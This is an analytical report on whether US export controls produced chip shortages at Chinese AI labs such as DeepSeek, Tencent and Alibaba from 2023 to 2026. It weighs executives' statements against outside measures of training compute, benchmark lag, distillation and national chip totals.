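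Comparisons with Nvidia show whether China can keep up, but not whether Chinese labs have enough chips for their own plans. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026, four times all the A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia legally sold to China. That would roughly double ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips, and would be plenty for a lab that only wanted to build another model like V3. But training compute has been more than doubling each year, so labs that want to keep pace would be shorter of chips than before even if the supply doubled.

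Memory production could eventually change this. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026.

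## When Chinese labs reported shortages in training, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Tencent and Baidu told investors that they had enough chips to keep improving their models for at least a year. The first solid reports of training problems concern events in mid-2025, and almost all involve DeepSeek. The table lists the reports by date.

| Date | Lab | What happened, or what the lab said | Shortage it points to | Quality of the evidence |
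|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | DeepSeek | Its founder calls the chip bans the company's main problem | No particular kind | On the record but vague |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek | It restricts new users and developers after R1 | Serving limit | Good, though the company blamed cyberattacks for the outages |
| May 2025 | Tencent | It has enough chips to train "a few more generations" of models | None in training | On the record, but meant to reassure |
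| Mid-2025 | DeepSeek | Training on Huawei's Ascend chips fails and a new model is late | Run delay | Good, from anonymous sources in two outlets |
| November 2025 | Tencent | It spends less than planned and limits the chips it rents out | Shortage for cloud customers | Good |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek | It blames V3.2's gaps in knowledge on too little training compute | Run-size limit | On the record, but without blaming chips |
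| January 2026 | Alibaba | Its Qwen team spends most of its computing on meeting existing demand | Research limit | On the record |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | It limits V4-Pro's throughput for lack of high-end computing | Serving limit | Strong |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | It has postponed training a multimodal model | Run delay | Anonymous, with cash as a second cause |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Its founder calls computing the biggest gap with the United States | Run-size limit | Unconfirmed minutes |
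| November 2026 | Tencent | A future Hunyuan model may take longer | Run delay | A forecast |

On this evidence, DeepSeek in early 2025 is the earliest well-supported case of a chip shortage limiting a lab's ability to serve users. The earliest well-supported delay to a training run came a few months later, when DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Good testimony that shortages limited research starts in January 2026. No lab has clearly stated that it planned a larger final training run and lacked the chips for it, although DeepSeek came close to saying so in December 2025.

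Most of these sources had something to gain. Executives on earnings calls want investors to believe that supplies are adequate, while founders who are raising money have reason to stress what they lack. Anonymous insiders may know only some of the facts. The most useful statements are specific and embarrassing to the speaker, such as a company's admission that its new product is slow.

### Liang Wenfeng's interview of July 2024

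DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given only two media interviews by January 2025, according to the Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Both were with the Chinese outlet Waves, one in 2023 and one in 2024. His well-known remarks about chips come from the 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. When Waves asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

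He had little reason to exaggerate. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for everything, so he had no outside investors to persuade. But he did not mention cancelling an experiment or shrinking a model, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s within the next five months with no sign of interruption. He may have been thinking mostly about the future. The remark shows that a leading lab considered chips its main constraint nine months after the H800 ban, but not what that constraint had prevented.

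Liang also said that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing to get the same results. Commentators have often misread this figure. Heim and Huang present it as DeepSeek's disadvantage in computing, and CSIS connected it with the H800's slow links. In the interview, Liang compares the best Chinese methods with the best international ones. He estimated that weaker model designs and training techniques doubled the computing a Chinese lab needed, and that learning less from each piece of data doubled it again:

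2 × 2 = 4

The figure describes how much computing a Chinese lab would need for a given result, not how much it had or how good its chips were. This need would worsen any shortage, since a lab that needs four times the computing can do only as much with 2,000 chips as a leader can with 500. But better research could reduce the need without new chips, and Liang said DeepSeek was trying to do that.

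### The model that DeepSeek could not train on Ascends

After R1's success in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, three people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The newspaper's 14 August article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems with the Ascend chips and delayed the model's release. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, citing the same article, adds that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

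Particle.news' *DeepSeek Delays R2 After Huawei Ascend Training Failures*, a news aggregator's summary, is more detailed but less reliable. It gives May 2025 as the original launch date and lists unstable hardware, slow links and immature software as the causes. It also mentions that labelling the training data took longer than expected, a problem unrelated to chips. According to the summary, DeepSeek moved the training back to Nvidia H20s and kept the Ascends for inference. The H20 would be an odd choice for pretraining a large model, but a sensible one if much of the remaining work was reinforcement learning.

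DeepSeek kept releasing models in the meantime. A week after the Financial Times report, it released V3.1, an update of V3. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had optimised V3.1 for Chinese chips. DeepSeek did not release its next newly pretrained flagship, V4, until April 2026.

A later account by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), supports the main claim. 36Kr reported that DeepSeek had a "relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025 while adapting to different chips, and that V4 was late partly because the company was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend. One insider also described disagreements about the direction of training and said Liang made demands that his staff found hard to reconcile.

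The two accounts are not fully independent, because the Financial Times report came out eight months before 36Kr's and 36Kr's sources could have read it. But they agree on the timing and the role of the chips, and a retelling of the earlier story would be unlikely to include unflattering details like the internal disputes. Together they make this the earliest well-supported delay to a training run.

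The length of the delay is much less certain. If the model planned for May 2025 became V4, it was 11 months late, but neither account establishes that it did. According to ChinaTalk, a failed run probably delayed V4 "by months".

The American controls were also only an indirect cause. Officials in Beijing asked DeepSeek to switch to Chinese chips, and when that failed, it still had Nvidia chips to go back to. Without the official pressure, it could probably have used those from the start. The controls gave Beijing a reason to want a Chinese supplier, and the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 made this more urgent. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek faced more of this pressure than its rivals, which relied on smuggled chips and Nvidia computing rented abroad. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Chinese labs in general had run out of chips by mid-2025.

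### V3.2 and the missing training compute

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges in its conclusion that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro "due to fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek plans to close this gap by scaling up pretraining.

This is the closest any DeepSeek paper comes to reporting a limit on the size of a training run. The admission is credible because a company gains nothing by listing its model's weaknesses in its launch paper. The researchers do not explain why the model had so little training.

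Part of the answer is that DeepSeek did not pretrain V3.2 from scratch. It continued from V3.1, which in turn continued from V3. The main new stage of pretraining used 943.7 billion tokens, and with V3's 37 billion active parameters the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (943.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 6% of the original V3 run. A year after V3, DeepSeek's best model still relied almost entirely on computing done in 2024.

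A chip shortage could explain this, but probably not fully. V3's main training stage took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Over the following year, the same cluster could have done six more runs of that size, or one run six times as large. DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, so it could not have used the whole cluster for one run, but it could still have done a larger run than V3's. The failed training run on Ascends probably explains some of the gap. If that run had succeeded, DeepSeek might have had a bigger model to release in 2025. In that case, the late model and V3.2's limited pretraining would have the same cause.

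The researchers make a similar complaint about post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and write that open models in general use too little computing power for it. DeepSeek had raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1, and the researchers expected more spending to further improve the model's reasoning.

Even this larger budget was small in absolute terms. Ten per cent of V3's main training stage is about 266,000 GPU-hours, which 2,048 H800s could supply in less than six days. The true figure was higher, because the researchers give 10% as a minimum and the total leaves out failed attempts. But DeepSeek could very likely have found the chips to double the budget. The researchers may have needed time to make longer training stable, a problem they discuss for several pages.

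The cost of serving users also affected the model that DeepSeek released. DeepSeek trained the standard version of V3.2 to give shorter answers to reduce deployment costs and delays. It also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers. On a test of olympiad-style mathematics, Speciale scored 84.5% with an average of 45,000 tokens per answer, while the standard version scored 78.3% with 27,000. Any company would weigh cost against quality in this way, so this is not by itself evidence of a shortage, but it shows how limited serving capacity can make a released model weaker than the best one the lab knows how to train.

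### V4 and the shortage of serving capacity

V4 came out in April 2026 in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That gives:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run was about three times the size of V3's. At the V3 run's speed per GPU, it would have taken roughly 160 days on 2,048 H800s, or 33 days on 10,000. If DeepSeek was willing to wait, it therefore did not need a much larger cluster than it had in 2024.

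V4-Pro arrived 16 months after V3, so DeepSeek's largest run had grown by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Epoch AI estimated 2.9 a year for Chinese models as a group. To match the 4.8-fold annual growth of leading models elsewhere, DeepSeek would have needed a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the most that 10,000 H800s could do in 90 days. Either a chip shortage or a year lost to a failed run would produce growth this slow, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

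In the V4 paper, DeepSeek's researchers estimate that V4 trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. Their discussion of limitations lists an overcomplicated design and an incomplete understanding of why training sometimes became unstable. It does not mention a shortage of training compute or serving capacity, so the paper does not help with this question.

DeepSeek was more open in the announcement that accompanied the model. It said in a footnote, translated by ChinaTalk, that "constraints on high-end compute" were limiting V4-Pro's throughput. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year. Chow and Chen report the same warning in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

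DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the best-documented case of a limit on a lab's capacity to serve a model. On launch day, DeepSeek told customers that V4-Pro, its best product, would be slow and expensive for months. It had also worked hard to make the model efficient. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needs and 10% of the memory for the conversation.

The earlier restrictions, after R1's release in early 2025, are easier to explain in other ways. Users had arrived suddenly, DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, and Liang reportedly told investors in 2026 that the company had not tried to keep the users who flooded in over one Spring Festival. If so, it had little reason to buy chips for them. By April 2026 DeepSeek had had more than a year to prepare for demand, but it still could not serve V4-Pro at full speed. In November 2026 one analyst told Kok and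 colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

Accounts conflict over which chips trained V4. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek both trained and ran it on Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained it on Nvidia's, and Chow and Chen write that leading Chinese models in general relied on American chips for training. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, cite reports of a mixture of H800s and Ascend 910Cs. The published evidence of Huawei's role mostly concerns inference. For example, DeepSeek tested one of its new methods for moving data between chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and reported the gains for inference. DeepSeek therefore more likely used Nvidia chips for pretraining, though it may have used Ascends for some of the later work.

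Insiders also told 36Kr that DeepSeek had considered a multimodal model, which would produce images or other media as well as text, but postponed training it mainly because the company lacked computing power and cash. If they are right, an actual shortage delayed this training run, with no change of chips involved. However, the sources were anonymous and blamed money as much as chips, while Liang had said less than two years earlier that money was never the problem.

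### What Liang reportedly told investors in 2026

DeepSeek closed its first funding round with outside investors in May 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a meeting at which Liang reportedly told investors that differences in computing power explained every gap with the United States, including the gaps in talent and model quality. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine.

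According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had fewer than 10,000 for most of the period since V3. That is well below the 27,700 H100 equivalents implied by the best-known outside estimate, from SemiAnalysis, and would make a real shortage in 2025 more plausible. But DeepSeek had reason to give a low number, since American officials had accused it of holding banned chips. "H-series" is also vague, since it could mean H800s or the much weaker H20s.

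In the most specific claim in the minutes, Liang reportedly said that the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on computing. That would be a clear limit on the size of its training runs, but the claim holds only under generous assumptions. Training such a model on the same 33 trillion tokens as V4-Pro would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 48 times the V3 run. At V3's training speed and a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $260 million, a small part of the $7.4 billion. With 20,000 H800s, the run would take about nine months.

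Liang may have counted experiments, reinforcement learning and the cost of serving such a large model. He may also have assumed much more training text. If the text grew in proportion to the parameters, the final run alone would cost over $4 billion. What he counted is unknown, so his claim shows only that DeepSeek considered models of that size out of reach.

A longer record of the same talks gives another reason for caution. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translates and annotates a transcript obtained by Tencent's technology news service, but does not check whether the meeting took place. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek started two years earlier with little money and few chips, but it began in May 2023, three years before the talks, and could draw on High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. Either the transcript is inaccurate or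 Liang was playing down what he started with. His complaint about limited computing power is probably sincere, since he also made it in 2024, when he was not looking for money, but the numbers attached to it are weak evidence.

### Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

The best testimony about a shortage of computing for research comes from Justin Lin, who was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models when he spoke at a Beijing conference in January 2026. Bloomberg reported him as saying that OpenAI put a huge amount of computing into research on the next generation of models, while his own team was stretched thin and used most of its computing just to meet existing demand. His account shows how having too little computing to serve users can also limit research.

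Lin was speaking on the record about his own employer, and his complaint did not help Alibaba sell anything. Researchers everywhere want more chips, and Alibaba could have given the Qwen team a larger share instead of putting customers first. But Alibaba had money to spend. In the quarter from July to September 2026, its capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60% from a year earlier, according to Chan. Because Alibaba spent this much and still had to ration computing among its teams, its shortage is better evidence of scarce chips than a shortage at a start-up with a small budget.

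At the same event, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.AI), raised the possibility that the gap between Chinese and American AI "is actually widening", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers had written much the same about open and closed models a month earlier. Tang's remark is more believable because it reflects poorly on an industry in which he sells models. But as quoted, it is about model quality and does not mention chips, so it is context rather than a report of a shortage.

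Zhipu had trouble serving its users. In April 2026, a Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk wrote that GLM-5.1 was an excellent model held back by a lack of inference computing. This is an outsider's judgement, made more than a year after DeepSeek's first restrictions.

Zhipu and MiniMax's stock-market listing documents are the most reliable source on what the two labs spent, because companies are legally responsible for the figures. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

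Both labs were also short of money, so the filings do not show that export controls caused their low spending. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the two labs, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Controls could still have hurt such a lab by raising the price of the chips it rented, but its total spending would not show this, because it might spend the same amount for less computing time.

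In November 2025, Moonshot's developers gave a rare first-hand description of their hardware while answering users' questions on Reddit. They said they used H800s and had fewer chips than American labs, but put every one to good use. So a leading Chinese start-up was still relying on H800s two years after Nvidia had to stop selling them to China. The developers did not mention any model they had been unable to train. Moonshot's warning a year later that its releases could take twice as long concerned the loss of computing rented abroad.

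### Tencent's changing account

Tencent has discussed its chips with investors more often than any other Chinese lab, so its statements are the best record of how one company's position changed. In March 2025, when it reported its 2024 results, it told investors that it had bought more AI chips in the fourth quarter to meet rising demand. Fortune (2025) reports that it planned to spend a low-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or more than $10 billion, on capital investment. Three weeks later, the US government imposed the licence requirement on the H20.

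On 14 May Tencent's president, Martin Lau, reassured analysts that the company had enough high-end chips to continue training "for a few more generations" of models, according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*. He said Tencent was also looking for ways to make inference more efficient, including better software. According to a translated account from GMT8 Press, a financial news site, Tencent would allocate chips first to advertising and content recommendation, because they earned money immediately, and then to training large models. In November 2023 Tencent had planned to reserve its best chips for training.

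Lau also argued that Tencent no longer needed to keep enlarging its training clusters as American companies did, because it was getting good results from smaller ones. That may have been true, especially after DeepSeek's success with about 2,000 chips, but a company that could not build a large cluster would say the same. Tencent's forecasts also changed suspiciously little. In November 2023 it said it had enough chips for at least "a couple more generations", and 18 months later it said it had enough for "a few more". The H20s it bought in between would have added little to its capacity for pretraining. Tencent's training runs may have grown slowly, since a company can make each "generation" small enough for the chips it has, or Tencent may have found other computing power, such as chips rented abroad.

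By November 2025 Tencent was admitting to a shortage of AI chips, although not in training. Mo and Goh (2025), in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*, report that the shortage was slowing Tencent's cloud growth because the company put its own needs ahead of renting chips to customers. When an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too little in AI, Lau replied that it had enough GPUs for internal use, according to Sun.

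Tencent's accounts support the claim of a shortage. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) puts its capital spending for the quarter at 12.98 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier and 32% from the previous quarter. Tencent would miss the spending target it had set in March. GMT8 Press' *Tencent lowers its 2025 capital expenditure guidance due to AI chip shortage* (2025) reports that Lau blamed a change in chip supply and denied any change in strategy. Tencent was profitable and did not spend all of its published budget, so its low spending is much harder to attribute to a lack of money than the small budgets of Zhipu or MiniMax, although blaming suppliers is also a convenient way for an executive to defend spending that looks too cautious.

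The fall from the previous quarter was about 6.1 billion yuan, or roughly $860 million. If all of it came from H20s that Tencent could not buy, at $12,000 each, Tencent was short about 70,000 chips. The US government was only partly responsible, because Beijing was also discouraging Chinese companies from buying H20s.

Tencent's cloud customers felt the shortage first, as all three big companies that discussed the H800 ban in 2023 had expected. Some of those customers may have been training models, and a refusal from Tencent could have led them to run fewer experiments or postpone a training run, but none of the reports identifies such a case.

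Tencent first warned of an effect on its own training a year later. On 18 November 2026, two days after the US government announced its rule on computing rented abroad, Lau told analysts that reduced access to advanced computing could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. He said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", no matter when a company had started leasing or building capacity overseas. This was a prediction, and including everyone kept Tencent from looking worse than its rivals. Even so, after three years of telling investors that training was safe, he had no obvious reason to alarm them. His warning also implies that Tencent had been counting on computers outside China to train its next models, which may be how it had had enough chips for so long.

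## The measured gap with US labs, and how much of it the controls explain

Founders and executives have reasons to exaggerate or to reassure, so their statements need checking against outside measurements. The two most important are how much computing Chinese labs put into training and how far their models trail American ones. The gap in training compute began to widen a year before the first chip rule. The gap between the models seems to have narrowed in 2026, when a delayed effect of the controls should have widened it.

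### Training compute diverged before the first rule

The growth rates for training compute, 2.9-fold a year for Chinese models and 4.8-fold for others, come from a January 2025 snapshot of Epoch AI's database, which held 485 Chinese models and 1,748 from elsewhere. Epoch AI kept only the models that ranked among the ten largest training runs in their group when they appeared, then removed all but language and multimodal models. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Epoch AI then fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute for each group, allowing one change in slope.

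Growth on the Chinese line slowed in October 2021. Chinese companies could still buy as many A100s as they could afford then, so the chip rules cannot have caused the slowdown. Chinese labs may have finished catching up from a low base, but the data are not enough to establish the reason.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models would take about two years to reach the level that others had reached in January 2025. At 2.9-fold annual growth, a two-year lag is a gap of about 8.4 times (2.9²). Extending both trends back gives a gap of 1.6 times in October 2021 and 2.7 times in October 2022, when the first rule was introduced.

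These figures depend on how the trend is fitted. A line for China that jumps upwards in April 2021 and then grows 3.5-fold a year fits slightly better by one statistical criterion, and would make the gap in January 2025 about 6.5 times. Counting only the largest model at each date gives growth of 3.1-fold a year for China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Depending on the version, the gap widened by 23% to 66% a year. Both candidate dates for the break in China's trend fall before the first rule.

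In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that the gap in training compute had grown since, "though not dramatically so". Its estimates for individual models help explain why the trend is hard to read. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. After September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points per year, according to Epoch AI.

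| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
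| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Epoch AI labels the computing figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. If they are right, GPT-5 took 4.4 times as much computing as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 took 33 times as much. The size of the gap depends heavily on the American model chosen for comparison. Epoch AI thinks xAI's models used their computing inefficiently.

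DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI all released leading open models in 2025 that were trained with 3.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These labs had different numbers of chips, so they more likely copied a design that worked than hit the same limit on run size, even though runs that stop growing are one sign of such a limit. OpenAI, which had far more chips, used a similar amount of compute for gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba used three times as much for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max still took less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

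### How many months behind

Epoch AI builds its index with a method from school testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then chooses the values that best predict all the scores it has observed:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch AI rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. A high score on an easy benchmark adds little to a model's capability estimate.

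By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek's V3.2, a typical case, scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April, seven and a half months earlier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses a similar method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and put it eight months behind, about level with GPT-5. V4-Pro came close to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition. On a programming test that CAISI has never published, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving. V4-Pro looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that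 DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

Later in 2026 the gap seemed to shrink. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 the day after its announcement in July. A preliminary ECI score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis scale that he considers better for comparisons over time. He counted the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first public proprietary model to match its score.

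| Chinese model | Months behind | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 | Raschka |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | 7.5 | Epoch AI's scores |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 8 | CAISI's tests |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2 | DeepSeek's chosen tests |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01, preliminary ECI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01, Intelligence Index |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3.1 | Raschka |
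| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2.1 | Raschka |

For a single model, the choice of test can change the measured gap by a factor of three or four. The gap looks even smaller in user votes. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's about 58% of the time.

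All these measures use only models that the public can test. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it, and American labs may have kept other strong models to themselves. The lag behind the best American model, released or not, is therefore longer than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

### The pattern a delayed effect should leave

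If the controls took effect late, Chinese training compute should have grown at its old rate until labs needed more chips than they had, and then grown more slowly. The capability lag should have held steady and then lengthened. Grunewald's estimate of the delays implies that the H800 ban would first have affected models between October 2024 and April 2026.

The expected lengthening is small. A lab that stays a year behind the leaders needs only about a fourteenth of their computing, so if nothing else differs between two labs, the lag in years is:

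lag = ln(compute gap) / ln(14)

A gap of 8.4 times corresponds to a lag of 9.7 months. Growth rates of 4.8 and 2.9 times a year widen the gap by 66% a year, which adds 2.3 months to the lag each year. Epoch AI's measured lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, partly because it grows every day until the next Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, with no change in either country's chips. Detecting a trend of 2.3 months a year amid this much variation would take several years of data.

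The training compute figures are no better for this purpose. They end in January 2025, three months into Grunewald's window. Epoch AI also allowed each trend line only one change of slope, which for the Chinese line came in 2021. A second slowdown in 2024 would therefore only have slightly lowered the average growth rate for the whole period.

The 2026 measurements are still evidence against the controls having had a large effect. On Raschka's scale, the lag at release was 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found that open models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. That gap was equal to 8 ECI points. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would have taken seven months, so closed models had sped up and open models had roughly kept pace.

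A backward-looking measure of the lag may miss a slowdown that has only begun. Scaling01 therefore also estimated how long Chinese labs would need to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The estimates for Moonshot and Z.AI ranged from 6.6 to 12.5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out seven months after Mythos Preview and beat Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview. This comparison mixes two indexes, and the one Raschka used tends to overrate Chinese models. Still, the release came near the early end of the forecast, which would be unlikely if a lack of chips had stalled Moonshot's training.

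### How copying hides a shortage

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, regardless of who paid for the computing behind it. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's training run without repeating it.

DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on them. Training the 32-billion-parameter model this way takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used to train V3. That model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1.

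How close a distilled model comes to its teacher can also depend heavily on the benchmark. A distilled version of R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but only 36% of its score on the harder AIME. V4-Pro's strong results on public mathematics tests and weak results on private programming tests are consistent with distillation, but other kinds of training aimed at well-known benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

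Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. It has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of similar campaigns. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long, MiniMax's would total 130 billion tokens, over 30 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. The 10,000 figure is a guess that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September 2026 US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. It also cites analysts who said this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

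Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, though not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. By the formula above, a threefold saving would shorten a lab's lag by five months, enough to offset more than two years of the widening that slower compute growth would cause. If Chinese labs began distilling on a large scale in 2025, the controls could have reduced the compute in their training runs without increasing their benchmark lag.

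Scaling01 found some sign of such a change on the Intelligence Index, where Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. Scaling01 offers several other explanations, including luck and the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, and does not put much weight on the date.

Chinese and American labs can copy each other's ideas. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and several labs followed within months, in some cases using several times less computing power. American labs also read DeepSeek's papers. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would improve in the meantime.

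Distillation also cannot fully replace chips. A lab still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a good reasoning model, and American companies can block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own computing, people and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They argue that the gap in months depends partly on how fast American labs move, because a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does. The lag is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese chips alone could support.

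### How much computing China has

Copying models through distillation does not affect national totals of AI chips. The two main estimates of China's share look far apart. ChinaTalk estimated that about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) were available to China in 2026, or about 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that this share was falling.

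Nearly all of the difference comes from what each of them counts.

| Source of computing | H100e | Share of world total | Does Epoch AI count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | 1.0% | No |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 2.3% | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 5.1% | No |
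| Total | 2,842,000 | 14.2% | |

The ChinaTalk rows that Epoch AI also counts add up to 5.8%, close to Epoch AI's own figure, but ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so the match is not independent confirmation. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a better check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaFLOP a second at the end of 2025. If the speech refers to 16-bit arithmetic, that equals 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

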